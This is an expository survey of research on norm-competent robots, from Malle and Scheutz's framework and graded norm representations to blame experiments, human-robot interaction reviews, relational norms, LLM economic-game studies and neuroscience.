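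Some sceptics hold that moral choice requires free will, or the ability to feel another's pain. Malle and Scheutz replied that most people understand free will as the capacity to choose and act without much obstruction. They also thought few people would deny that an agent acts morally if it reduces others' pain through careful thought, without feeling any itself. They considered emotion more important in communication. If a robot coldly remarks that a man deserves a significant amount of blame for hitting a child, it may upset the listener, who expects some concern or outrage. They also predicted that people will regard robots as low in status, so social norms will sometimes require a robot to keep its criticism to itself.

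Malle and Scheutz allowed a machine to have some components without others, and to have them in degrees, whereas Moor had sorted whole machines into types. Young children similarly can spot a violation well before they reliably follow the norm themselves. Malle and Scheutz predicted that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with obligations and some rights, if it appears to have norms and at least one of the other four components. Psychologists can test this prediction, and Malle and Scheutz were among those who ran experiments on how people blame robots.

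The framework lists what ordinary people expect of one another, and Malle and Scheutz were careful not to present it as an account of "true" moral competence. The list is definite enough for engineers to build from and psychologists to test, but it can't show that people expect the wrong things.

### A definition with two conditions

Malle and Scheutz treated the norm system as the foundation, but found that researchers knew little about how people hold norms in mind. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand this of each other. They call the first condition prevalence and the second normative demand.

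Like Bicchieri's account, the definition excludes mere preferences and general values. It also leaves out punishment, since a community might maintain a norm without ever having to punish anyone.

The definition also separates three things that a robot designer might confuse. A norm exists in a community if the two conditions hold. An agent represents the norm if it knows that they hold. It complies with the norm only if it tries to follow the instruction because the conditions hold. A visitor who whispers in a library because she has lost her voice, or a robot that is quiet because its loudspeaker is broken, conforms to the norm without complying with it.

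The definition draws on Bicchieri's work but replaces her expectations with behaviour and demands, and the two accounts can give different answers about whether a norm exists. The nurses were all content for the robot to wait, but each thought her colleagues would mind. On Bicchieri's account, they live under a norm because of these beliefs about each other. The second condition of the 2019 definition also requires them to demand something of each other, for example by grumbling at a colleague who lets the robot wait, so there is no norm if they all keep quiet.

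From the definition and some early research, Malle and colleagues derived six properties of human norms:

1. Norms are of several deontic types. They prescribe, prohibit or permit an action.
2. They are specific to contexts. When people stated what one is supposed to do in various everyday scenes, 95% of the norms they gave applied to only one scene.
3. They are prevalent in the community. The eight norms that people stated most often for a scene had prevalence rates from 94% for the top one down to 21% for the eighth.
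4. Normative demand comes in degrees. An action may be anything from "suggested" to "required", or from "frowned upon" to "forbidden".
5. When norms conflict, so that every available action violates at least one of them, people have to take these degrees into account.
6. The norms for a context have a structure, plausibly a network with strong or widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge.

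Malle and colleagues describe the research behind these figures as initial or preliminary, and they don't give the number of participants. The prevalence percentages also appear to measure how many participants mentioned a norm rather than how many people follow it. For example, hardly anyone would write "keep your shoes on" under a picture of a library, though nearly everyone keeps their shoes on in one.

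### What people listed and what they recognised

In a later chapter, *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) report two studies and call the share of people who mention a norm "consensus". For the first study, they recruited 80 people online and showed each person pictures of four of eight scenes. Participants had up to 60 seconds per scene. Some typed what one is supposed to do there, and the rest typed what one is not allowed to do. Two assistants grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "read" and "read a book", and the researchers kept the ten most common norms of each type for each scene.

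Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 (46%) of the 80 prohibitions. The figure for prescriptions is a little below the previous year's 95%, and the figure for prohibitions suggests that many of them apply in more than one place. Both results depend on which scenes the researchers chose. A library, a cave and a beach have little in common, but a library and a lecture hall would probably have shared more norms.

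In the second study, 100 people saw four scenes and decided whether each of 14 actions was prescribed, or whether it was prohibited. Half of the actions came from the list for that scene and half from the lists for other scenes. People accepted the scene's own prescriptions quickly and almost unanimously. They rejected prescriptions from other scenes only about half the time.

Malle and colleagues concluded that context specificity was very strong in both studies. This seems to overstate the result of the second. People who would never list a norm for a restaurant may still agree, if asked, that it applies there. The numbers from the first study may reflect which norms a place brings to mind more than which norms hold there, and a robot needs to know both.

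For prohibitions, the difference between a scene's own norms and the others was statistically significant but much weaker, and people were slower to recognise them. The researchers concluded that a robot must know the prescriptions for any context it enters, because these tell it what to do, whereas even an endless list of prohibitions only rules things out. However, collecting norms by asking people can leave out important prohibitions, because people name fewer prohibitions than prescriptions and are least likely to name the ones that nobody breaks. Library visitors, for example, would not think to say that a robot must not block the fire exit while it charges.

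### Putting numbers on norms

A robot's planning software needs numbers for the strength of norms, and one way to get them is from people's use of language. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle reports four studies in which people largely agreed on how to rank expressions such as "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden" by strength. This ranking helps, but it doesn't establish whether "forbidden" is twice or ten times as strong as "frowned upon".

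The simplest logical format for a norm is a conditional: if the context is C, then action A is prescribed. Malle and colleagues had doubts about this in 2019, because the standard conditional of logic behaves badly with obligations. For one thing, it counts as true whenever its first part is false, so "if this is a library, shouting is required" would be true in every bakery. They therefore preferred to let an operator D relate the action directly to the context:

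D(A, C) = a value from 0 to 1

A value of 0 means the action is prohibited in that context, 0.5 means it is permitted and optional, and 1 means it is prescribed. Values in between express weaker prohibitions and prescriptions. They also described a proposal to treat prevalence as the uncertainty about this value, expressed as a confidence interval around it. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle's *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* had already combined deontic logic with Dempster-Shafer theory, which expresses uncertainty as a range of support instead of a single probability.

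The interval is a compact representation, but it mixes two kinds of uncertainty. A wide interval could mean that people often ignore the norm, or that the robot has had little time to observe them. In 2020 Malle and colleagues kept prevalence as a separate number. They also changed the demand scale to run from −1 (the strongest prohibition) through 0 (permission) to +1 (the strongest prescription). Doubling a value on the 2019 scale and subtracting 1 converts it to the new scale.

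### A question in the reading room

In a silent reading room, a visitor asks a library robot aloud where the atlases are. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the model. On the 2019 scale, speaking aloud in the reading room has a value of 0.1, close to prohibited, and answering a visitor's question has a value of 0.8, fairly strongly prescribed.

Malle and colleagues want the robot to minimise the penalty for violating norms, with larger penalties for stronger norms. A simple formula for the penalty, also invented for this example, doubles the norm's distance from 0.5. Speaking aloud then has a penalty of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and ignoring the question has a penalty of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

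| What the robot does | Cost of speaking aloud | Cost of not answering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers aloud | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Stays silent | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shows the answer on its screen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot can only speak, it faces a true conflict, because each of its options violates a norm, and it should stay silent. A robot with a screen can satisfy both norms by showing the visitor a map to the atlases. For this to work, the designer has to include showing a map among the robot's possible actions, and the robot has to search for an action that satisfies both norms before it settles for the lesser violation. If the visitor is blind, a map won't help her, and the robot would do better to lead her into the corridor and speak to her there.

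Small changes to the assumptions can change the choice between the two worse options. If the value for speaking aloud could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, and the value for answering from 0.7 to 0.9, then the penalty for answering aloud lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and the penalty for silence between 0.4 and 0.8. These ranges overlap, so the robot can't be certain that silence is better and might ask a librarian.

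An algorithm by Daniel Kasenberg and Scheutz, which Malle and colleagues cite as an example, also gives longer violations a larger penalty. If the penalties above apply to every second, a three-second answer adds up to 2.4, while leaving the visitor unanswered for a minute adds up to 36, so the robot should now answer. Most librarians would probably agree, but the result depends on somebody deciding to count seconds.

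The sums may also remind readers of the fixed weights that MedEthEx's designers had rejected for their duties. No set of weights could reproduce all four of their training verdicts. The norm model avoids this problem because an action's value can differ from one context to the next. But if designers may add a new context whenever the sums give the wrong verdict, they can make the model fit almost any verdict, so it explains less.

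### Four kinds of evidence for a norm

In 2019, Malle and colleagues thought that learning was the greatest challenge in designing a norm-competent machine. They began with how people learn norms, and distinguished four kinds of evidence.

Explicit instructions are the most direct way to learn a norm. A sign or a remark can state the norm, and words such as "suggested" or "required" indicate its strength. Signs are rare, though, and spoken instructions may be rarer. Patterns of behaviour are easier to find. A newcomer to a cafeteria looks to see whether people clear their own dishes, and children infer norms in this way from the age of two or three.

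The consequences of behaviour are also evidence of norms. If people regularly do something that takes effort or benefits others, such as tipping or holding a door open, they are probably following a norm. The remaining kind of evidence is approval and disapproval. Anyone who hears a queue-jumper being told off learns that queue-jumping is prohibited, and can guess from the tone how strong the prohibition is.

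A robot needs more than one kind of evidence to identify a norm. At an ice-cream stand on a hot beach, for example, many people queue and many eat ice cream, so a robot that only counted them would find the two behaviours equally common. Only the queuing follows a norm. One clue is that people queue in much the same way but eat in many different ways. A better clue is that people wait even though everyone would rather order immediately. The robot could get further confirmation by seeing how the others treat someone who pushes in.

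Robots that learn norms by watching people face the familiar problem that an obeyed prohibition produces nothing to observe. They also learn little from praise, because people seldom praise each other for merely meeting a norm, such as standing in line. Disapproval is more informative, but it is less frequent in communities where people behave well, and those are the communities where one would want a robot to learn.

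The learning methods of the time also had difficulties. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what others do and what rewards and punishments they receive, and infers what they value. Without further help, a program observing a classroom would infer that the teacher keeps breaking norms, because she walks about and talks while the pupils sit and listen. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot tries things and learns from the feedback, but few hospitals would let it learn by trial and error what upsets patients. Designers could let the robot practise in a virtual world, but Malle and colleagues suspected that building one might be as hard as programming the norms from the start.

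They also objected that most such programs learn how to behave without learning any norms. Such a program can report which action is best in a situation, but not whether the reason is a norm, a habit or convenience. It can't recognise that two norms conflict or explain to a startled visitor why it acted as it did. This is the same grey area as in Moor's scheme, but here it causes practical problems. Kasenberg and Scheutz had developed algorithms that learn explicit norms from behaviour and can detect conflicts, but no algorithm could yet use consequences. To do so, a robot would have to infer what people want and compare what they did with what they gave up.

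As a shortcut, Malle had earlier proposed in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that robots be fed films and television, with people helping to categorise what happens, because these show both norm violations and the reactions to them. But drama consists largely of people breaking norms, so a robot taught this way would see few examples of people following them.

By 2019 he and his co-authors favoured a hybrid approach. Scientists would identify the norms for a robot's role and community and install them at the start, and the robot would then revise them by observing people, taking instruction and asking for advice. They noted that a robot in a social setting has many teachers. Some will be bad, as Microsoft found when users corrupted its chatbot Tay. They answered that children have bad teachers too, and that communities must make up for them. This answer is a little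 hopeful, because a child has a few adults who correct her for years, while a public chatbot can meet thousands of strangers in a day.

### The norm-learning game

In 2020 Malle, now working with computer scientists at Brown, turned this approach into a method with four stages:

1. The researchers choose the community and the robot's role, and find out which norms apply. For a nurse's assistant, they would combine studies like the two above with training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. The result is a Starting Norm Base.
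2. They put these norms into a program without a body, which uses them to plan its actions.
3. People from the community play a Norm-Learning Game with the program and correct its plans, which produces a Refined Norm Base.
4. The researchers repeat the process and add abilities such as recognising scenes and understanding speech. Later rounds take place in virtual reality, and a physical robot goes to work only when the system has proved reliable.

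The Starting Norm Base is like a cube, with contexts along one side, actions along another and degrees of demand along the third. When the robot enters a context, it consults only the slice for that context. It treats any action missing from the slice as irrelevant there, which saves a great deal of computing.

In the simplest version of the game, a human teacher tells the program that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants it to take Ms Jones her medication. The program proposes a series of actions. If it plans to walk straight in because the door is open, the teacher can point out that announcing itself is more important, and the program adjusts the two values. The teacher can also correct its mistakes about where it is, or add a norm it lacks, such as needing the chief physician's permission to pick up pain medication. Because the game takes place in text, the program's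 mistakes can't frighten patients. The teacher can also mention prohibitions, which the program would have had difficulty learning by watching staff who obey them.

Norms also change how the program plans. In a Markov decision process, a standard planning framework, the software looks for the series of actions that earns the most reward, and the reward depends on the states it reaches. Telling someone something politely or bluntly leads to the same state, in which the person has the information, so Malle and colleagues gave value to the action itself. They also made speed and energy saving into norms, for example a mild "be efficient" with a value of 0.3 on the scale from −1 to +1, so that the program can weigh speed against politeness in the same units. The program loses reward for violating a norm but gains none for complying, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for not crashing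 into objects.

Efficiency doesn't fit the definition of a norm well, although treating it as one is convenient. Members of a community must demand a norm of each other, and on many wards the pressure for speed would come from management. The researchers propose letting people in the community teach the robot how to strike the balance, but patients and administrators would presumably teach it different values.

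Malle and colleagues had a detailed plan for a norm-competent robot, but the chapter's results all come from the studies with human participants. They reported no measurements of how well a robot, or even the program, learned from the game, and wrote that a full test was "yet to come".

### What the model leaves open

The whole model depends on the robot recognizing what context it is in. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) had explored two models of how a context activates norms, and the 2019 paper describes two possibilities. An agent might first conclude from many features that it is in a library and then call up the norms for libraries. Or each feature might call up its own norms, so that a stranger's phone activates "don't touch" and a person giving a speech activates "don't interrupt", without the agent identifying the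 place as a whole. Nobody knew which process people use.

In 2019 the authors judged that sophisticated scene understanding was not possible for the artificial agents of the day. Programs had become good at classifying objects, but recognising who was doing what, in which role and in which place, was, they wrote, "currently out of reach". They wrote this before researchers began testing large language models on norms. In the 2020 method the teacher states the context, which avoids the problem at first. But the robot must later make finer distinctions, because a patient's room with a doctor in it is a different context from the same room with a visitor. A robot may learn to be quiet in patients' rooms, and later that it should answer if the patient asks a question. Splitting the context in this way settles the conflict between the two norms without weighing one against the other, but the number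 of contexts soon grows.

How norm networks are organised is also largely a guess. The authors expected many small clusters of norms, one for each kind of context, with short paths between them. They based this partly on research into networks of word meanings, though they noted that norms probably differ from words. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, had brought together two computer scientists and four psychologists to work on such basic properties, which shows that much of the psychology the engineers needed was still missing.

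A high value in the model means that people strongly demand something, not that it is good. In a community that demands honour killing, the value would be close to 1. When people asked Malle whose norms a robot should learn, he answered in his 2015 essay that it should obviously learn those of its community, as a newborn does. But a newborn may grow up to reject some of those norms, while the robot can learn only from the community's own behaviour and feedback. The norm-learning game helps a little, because the program can point out inconsistencies in what its teachers tell it, and they might then reconsider. It would not object if their teaching were consistently cruel.

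## How people judge robots: experiments from psychology and neuroscience

In 2020, Malle and his co-authors proposed a method for giving a robot the norms of the community it will join. Their studies collected norms by asking what people should do in a particular place. The method works only if the norms people hold for each other carry over to machines, and they may not. Nurses who expect a colleague to sit with a lonely patient might not want a machine to do so, and they might forgive a tired porter for a mistake they would hold against a robot.

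Psychologists usually test how people judge robots by telling the same story to different groups, with a person as the main character in one version and a machine in the other. If the judgments differ, people are holding the machine to different norms or applying the same norms differently.

### Blame in a rescue dilemma

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, reported what they called the first comparison of this kind. They ran two online experiments, with 316 people in total, using a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can save several people from a runaway vehicle by diverting it towards one other person.

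In their version, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting the rails in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. The agent can switch the train onto a side rail, which would save the miners but kill a man working there with a headset on. Participants judged whether switching was permissible. They then learned what the agent had decided and rated how much blame it deserved.

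People were more inclined to expect the sacrifice from the robot than from the man. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that they blamed the man considerably more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot almost as much for leaving it alone as for switching it. They differed only modestly in what they would permit each to do. In the first experiment, 73.5% thought it was permissible for the robot to switch the train, and 65.4% thought it was permissible for the man. With 127 participants, this gap could easily be due to chance.

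Readers can imagine almost anything when they see a phrase like "state-of-the-art repair robot". For *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz therefore worked with the design researcher Jodi Forlizzi and added drawings to the story. The agent was a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI with surveillance cameras. The text was identical for the two robots, so any difference in how people judged them would have to come from the drawings.

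In the first of three experiments, 633 participants blamed the mechanical robot more for doing nothing than for sacrificing one person to save many, but blamed the human more for making the sacrifice. They judged the humanoid robot and the AI much like the human. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people find this sacrifice more acceptable from a robot than from a human, but only if the robot looks like a machine.

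The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Only the mechanical robot differed significantly from the human, but a claim about appearance requires a difference between the two robots, and that difference was not significant (p = .11). The pattern also disappeared when the text described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of onto the side rail. The second experiment, with 941 people, did not replicate the result. The third, with 423 people, found it again, but only marginally. In the version with drawings, the difference between human and mechanical robot had a p-value of .08. In the version without drawings, Malle and Scheutz reported .031, which appears to come from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about .06.

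Malle and Scheutz published the failed experiment in full and said the effect was small enough that occasional failures were likely. This is plausible, since their later paper, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2020), reported an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, small by the usual conventions, across studies with more than 3,000 Americans.

### The same norms, but different blame

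An early study with Japanese students found no difference between robots and humans. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, repeated the comparison with larger samples. The first experiment used the mine story with 503 people in Japan. The second ran in Japan and the United States at the same time. In it, the agent could stop the train only by opening a chute through which one miner would fall to his death. The table gives average blame ratings on a slider from none to the most possible.

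| Experiment | Human acts | Human refrains | Robot acts | Robot refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2016, first experiment, mechanical robot shown | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| US, 2016, third experiment, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Japan, 2021, first experiment | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Japan and US, 2021, second experiment | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In all four rows, acting adds more blame for the human than for the robot. This was also true, though not significantly, in the failed experiment of 2016, where acting added 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the robot. In 2016 the two agents differed mainly when they acted, with people blaming the human much more. In 2021 people blamed them almost equally for acting, and the difference appeared when they refrained.

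Part of the reason may be how the researchers handled participants who refused to blame a machine. In the 2016 experiments, between 23% and 36% said that a robot or an AI was not a proper target of blame, and many of them set the slider to zero. The 2016 averages in the table include these people, while Komatsu and colleagues left them out. If a third of a group answers zero, an average of 24 for the whole group means an average of 36 for everyone else, which is much closer to the ratings for humans.

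Komatsu and colleagues separate norm judgments, about what an agent may or should do, from blame judgments, which also depend on intentions, reasons and whether the agent could have done otherwise. Americans applied about the same norms to both robots and humans. In the second experiment, 54.8% would permit the robot to open the chute and 56.8% the human, and Scheutz and Malle had also found no difference in their own replications. The claim in the 2015 paper's subtitle that people apply different moral norms to robots therefore seems too strong, at least for this dilemma in the United States. In Japan, 50.6% would permit the robot to act and only 39.7% the human.

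The difference in blame appeared in both countries, although it was not significant in the American sample alone. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that it may arise mainly because people blame a man less when they can easily imagine why he would shrink from killing someone. They have no similar explanation for a robot that does nothing. If this is right, a robot could follow the same norm as a person, make the same choice and still get more blame. A good explanation of its choice might reduce the blame more than following a different norm would, and Komatsu and colleagues recommend testing this.

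Their results are also relevant to Malle and Scheutz's framework of moral competence, which predicts that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it appears to have norms and some related capacities. Most participants judged the robot, but about 25% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese refused at some point, typically saying that a robot has no conscience or only does what its programmers decided. Participants objected much more often to blaming the robot than to saying what it was permitted to do.

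### Robots are not simply expected to save the most lives

Unlike the mine experiments, studies of other dilemmas suggest that people do not always want robots to maximise the number of survivors. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which a robot could save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. People judged the robot more favourably when it saved the innocent victim. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, which describes this research, people judged a human lifeguard no more harshly for one choice than for the other. They apparently allowed the robot less freedom than the human.

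According to the same review, people accept a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the identical decision by a machine, even when the consequences are the same. They accept both human and machine nurses disobeying an order that would violate the patient's autonomy. The Andersons' ethicist had scored cases like these without considering whether the adviser was a person or a program, but if the review is right, the scores would sometimes need to differ between the two.

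Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* offers a more general explanation. Across nine studies, people disliked machines making morally relevant decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. But a general aversion cannot explain why people accept some of a machine's decisions and not others. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) examines two parts of a perceived mind separately: agency (roughly, the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). Komatsu and colleagues found that Japanese participants attributed more of both to robots than Americans did, but neither attribution predicted the differences between the countries.

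*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* calls the evidence on blame mixed and strongly dependent on context, which seems fair. Nobody can yet calculate how people will adjust a human norm for a machine, so a designer would have to test each case.

### What studies of everyday norms measured

Few robots will ever have to choose between miners, and the closest evidence about more ordinary situations, such as queues, corridors and quiet rooms, comes from human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots deal with each other. *The Role of Social Norms in Human–Robot Interaction* (2025), a journal article by Steven Lawrence and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, systematically reviews this work. An earlier version is part of Lawrence's thesis, *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (2023).

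For the thesis version, the reviewers searched five databases up to February 2023 and found 3,227 records. Removing duplicates and irrelevant papers left 204 to read in full. The reviewers dropped 118 of these, more than half, because they contained no qualifying user study. The final set had 69 studies from 2006 to 2023.

The reviewers sorted the studies by whether the robot followed or violated norms, and by the type of norm. Navigation and communication are the most common of the twelve categories, with 18 entries each. In a typical navigation study, a robot either keeps a polite distance or cuts across someone's path, and participants rate how safe, polite or intelligent it seems. Other studies looked at how close a robot should come, how it should behave in a group, or whether it cheats.

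Lawrence concluded that people generally find robots more acceptable, trustworthy and effective when they follow social norms. But in one study of robots waiting for a lift, people found the robot less intrusive and disruptive when it took a fixed position outside the queue than when it joined the queue. People queue partly because each of them wants to be served fairly, an interest that robots don't have. In two other studies, following the norm didn't reliably make the robot seem more socially intelligent. Responses also varied by culture, with Chinese participants more likely than Americans to trust a robot that made its recommendations indirectly.

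Many of the reviewed studies used online surveys or simulations, and most relied on questionnaires. Lawrence recommends having participants meet robots directly and measuring their behaviour and physiology. Little of the research covered general manners, such as keeping one's voice down in a quiet place.

The review excluded papers primarily about moral judgment unless they had a clear connection to social norms. This is a sensible way to keep a review manageable, but it leaves a gap that reflects a division between fields. Psychologists have carefully measured permissibility and blame in stories about disasters, while HRI researchers have measured comfort and trust in everyday situations. It would be useful to know how much people blame a robot for an everyday offence such as cutting in line.

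### A robot that cheats in a scavenger hunt

Lawrence then ran an experiment that followed some of these recommendations. Participants played a competitive scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a real laboratory. For one group, the robot played properly. For the other, it broke four norms:

- It stole an object that the participant was supposed to collect.
- It damaged boxes marked "fragile" to reach an object.
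- It made a disruptive noise, although other people shared the laboratory.
- It used part of the participant's turn to finish its own.

Lawrence classified the theft and the damage as violations of injunctive norms, which concern what people approve of, and the other two as violations of descriptive norms, which concern what people usually do. This distinction resembles Bicchieri's two kinds of expectation. Taking someone's turn, however, would probably violate both kinds of norm.

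The researchers gave participants questionnaires about trust, discomfort, enjoyment and the robot's competence, and filmed them during the game. They also attached two sensors to one hand. One measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly under stress or excitement. The other used light to detect the pulse, from which the researchers calculated how much the time between heartbeats varied.

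Participants who met the rude robot trusted it less, enjoyed the game less and felt more discomfort, and the sensors also registered changes. Lawrence had predicted that participants would also consider the robot less competent, but his summary of the main findings does not mention this, perhaps because a robot that steals well can still seem competent.

The physical encounter is a considerable advantage over a story on a screen, but the violations did more than break norms. Losing an object or part of a turn also puts a participant at a disadvantage in the game, and would probably make it less enjoyable even if the robot had made an innocent mistake. A loud noise can raise skin conductance simply because it is loud. The researchers could have isolated the effect of a norm by adding a group that suffered the same losses and noises within the rules of the game. The experiment shows that the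 violations together upset people, but it can't show how much of the upset comes from breaking the norms.

### Norms that depend on the relationship

Most of these experiments compare "a robot" with "a human". But people usually deal with each other in specific roles, such as nurse, boss or friend, and a remark that is fine from one may be impertinent from another. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, think researchers should also study machines in specific roles. The paper has more than 60 authors, including philosophers, psychologists, relationship scientists, lawyers and AI researchers.

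A relational norm specifies what the parties to a relationship owe each other, or must not do, because of that relationship. Earp and colleagues distinguish four functions that relationships can serve:

- Care: one party looks after the needs of the other.
- Transaction: the parties exchange benefits and keep some account of them.
- Hierarchy: one party directs and the other follows.
- Mating: the parties are sexual or romantic partners.

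Relationships combine these functions in different proportions, and the norms may differ for each side. For example, a boss is allowed to give an employee orders, but not vice versa.

In their example, a user tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot answers that it can't discuss his personal life and that he should look for help elsewhere. Whether this answer is appropriate depends on the chatbot's purpose, not on the words alone. If the chatbot is supposed to screen people for mental health problems, the answer is a bad failure. If it is a maths tutor, the answer may be a reasonable boundary, and the user may even feel embarrassed about having said too much.

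A robot therefore needs information about its role as well as its location. In the same hospital room, a robot might be the patient's carer, the nurse's assistant or the pharmacy's courier. If the patient is crying, the carer should probably ask why, while the courier should perhaps fetch someone.

Earp and colleagues list differences between humans and AI systems that could give a machine different norms from a human in the same role. An AI system doesn't get tired and probably has no conscious experience. A considerate patient hesitates to wake a night nurse for company, but doesn't have that reason to hesitate if the carer never sleeps. The relationship is also "layered", because a company shapes what the machine does. Listening for hours is generous in a friend, but a company whose product does this may be collecting data or selling a subscription. Earp and colleagues also warn that people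 could become dependent on such machines, or start to expect the same tireless patience from each other.

These are good reasons to expect differences, but the differences still need to be measured. In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025), Madeline Reinecke, Andreas Kappes and colleagues proposed a way to do this. Researchers would ask people what they expect from each party in a range of human relationships, then ask about the same relationships with an AI in one of the roles. Comparing the answers would show where expectations differ. For example, if people expect as much care from an AI tutor as from a human one but refuse to take orders from it, designers would know which norms to keep. They also want to track the answers over time, since expectations may change as people get used to such machines.

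Such a survey would be a more systematic version of the comparisons in the mine experiments. Like them, it could show only what people expect, which Reinecke and colleagues treat as just one part of deciding which norms to adopt.

### Dividing ten pounds

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) measured how a norm changes when a large language model (LLM), rather than a person, acts on somebody's behalf.

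Their first experiment used the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has no say. A representative sample of 1,153 people in the UK rated all eleven ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds. Half read that a person made the split, and the others read that the person had delegated the decision to an LLM.

Participants could earn an extra 50p if their rating of a randomly chosen split matched the most common rating in their group, so they had a reason to report what they thought others would say rather than their own opinions. This makes the method well suited to studying social norms in Bicchieri's sense, which depend on people's beliefs about what others think. The four possible ratings were evenly spaced from −1 ("very socially inappropriate") to +1 ("very socially appropriate").

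Participants rated the equal split as the most appropriate choice for both the person and the LLM. But they rated the LLM's choice as less appropriate than the person's in the eight of eleven cases where the recipient got £7 or less. The largest difference was 0.21 for giving £4, which is a little under a third of one level on the rating scale. Even for the equal split, the LLM's rating was 0.20 lower. For gifts of £8 or more, there was no reliable difference in the main tests.

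The second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, used the Ultimatum Game, in which the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Players who reject an unfair offer enforce a norm at their own expense. Niszczota and Antoniou expected people to think it less appropriate for an LLM to do this, because people usually see machines as tools that serve rather than punish. They found no significant difference overall, so people appear willing to let a machine turn down a bad offer on someone's behalf.

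People thought it more appropriate for a human to reject an offer from the LLM than one from another human, but the difference was significant only for offers of 6 or more out of 10, which favour the responder. There was no reliable difference for low offers, so resentment at being cheated by a machine doesn't explain the result. People may instead think that nobody owes a machine the courtesy of accepting a generous offer, though the experiment didn't test that.

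In the first experiment, too, the reason for the lower ratings is uncertain. Only the person in the LLM group handed over a decision about someone else's money, and participants may have disapproved of the delegation more than of the machine. A third group, in which the person delegates to another human, could separate the two explanations.

A robot whose numerical norms came from people's judgments of human actions would still pick the action that people consider best. However, it would overestimate how acceptable people find that action when a robot performs it, which matters if the robot must decide whether to act or leave the matter to a person.

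### What neuroscience has supplied

The experiments so far come from psychology and economics. Neuroscience has contributed less than you might expect from how often it is listed as a relevant discipline, and most of that work concerns how people make moral judgments about each other.

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Areas associated with emotion were more active when a dilemma involved harming someone up close, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, than when it involved pulling a switch. Greene developed this into the theory that emotion drives people to reject sacrificing one person to save several, and reasoning leads them to accept it.

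Brain scans show only which activity accompanies a judgment, so studies of patients with brain damage provide better evidence of causes. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Michael Koenigs and colleagues studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for social emotions. These patients were unusually willing to endorse emotionally repugnant sacrifices that would save more lives, but their judgments about other dilemmas were much like everyone else's. Emotion therefore seems to influence some moral judgments, though the sample was small.

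Researchers still dispute the larger theory, which divides answers into emotional and reasoned ones. Komatsu and colleagues cite work that finds this division lacks theoretical, methodological and empirical support. They take no position on the mental processes behind people's answers to the dilemma, and their experiments don't depend on any particular view of the brain.

Fewer studies have examined reactions to robots. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues, in *Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI* (2014), showed 14 people videos of a human, a toy dinosaur robot and an inanimate object being treated affectionately or violently. Affection towards the human and towards the robot produced similar activity in brain areas involved in emotion. Violence towards them produced different activity, which the researchers interpreted as greater concern for the human.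 Yutaka Suzuki and colleagues (2015) recorded the brain's electrical activity while 15 people looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some of them in painful situations such as a knife cutting a finger. The later part of the brain's response to the painful situations was similar for both, but an earlier part seemed weaker for the robot hands.

These studies suggest that people can respond to a robot's apparent suffering with some of the same processes they use for humans. What people feel when someone hurts a robot matters for robot ethics, but these studies provide little evidence about what people expect a robot to do. None tested a social norm such as queuing or keeping quiet.

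One argument for including neuroscientists on the team is that humans are the only known beings with full moral competence, so anyone who wants to build a morally competent machine should find out how the human brain produces it. The obvious objection is that a robot only has to match people's conduct, not the mechanism behind it. A visitor crying in a hospital corridor can see whether the robot waits, but she has no way to see, and no reason to care, whether any part of it corresponds to a prefrontal cortex.

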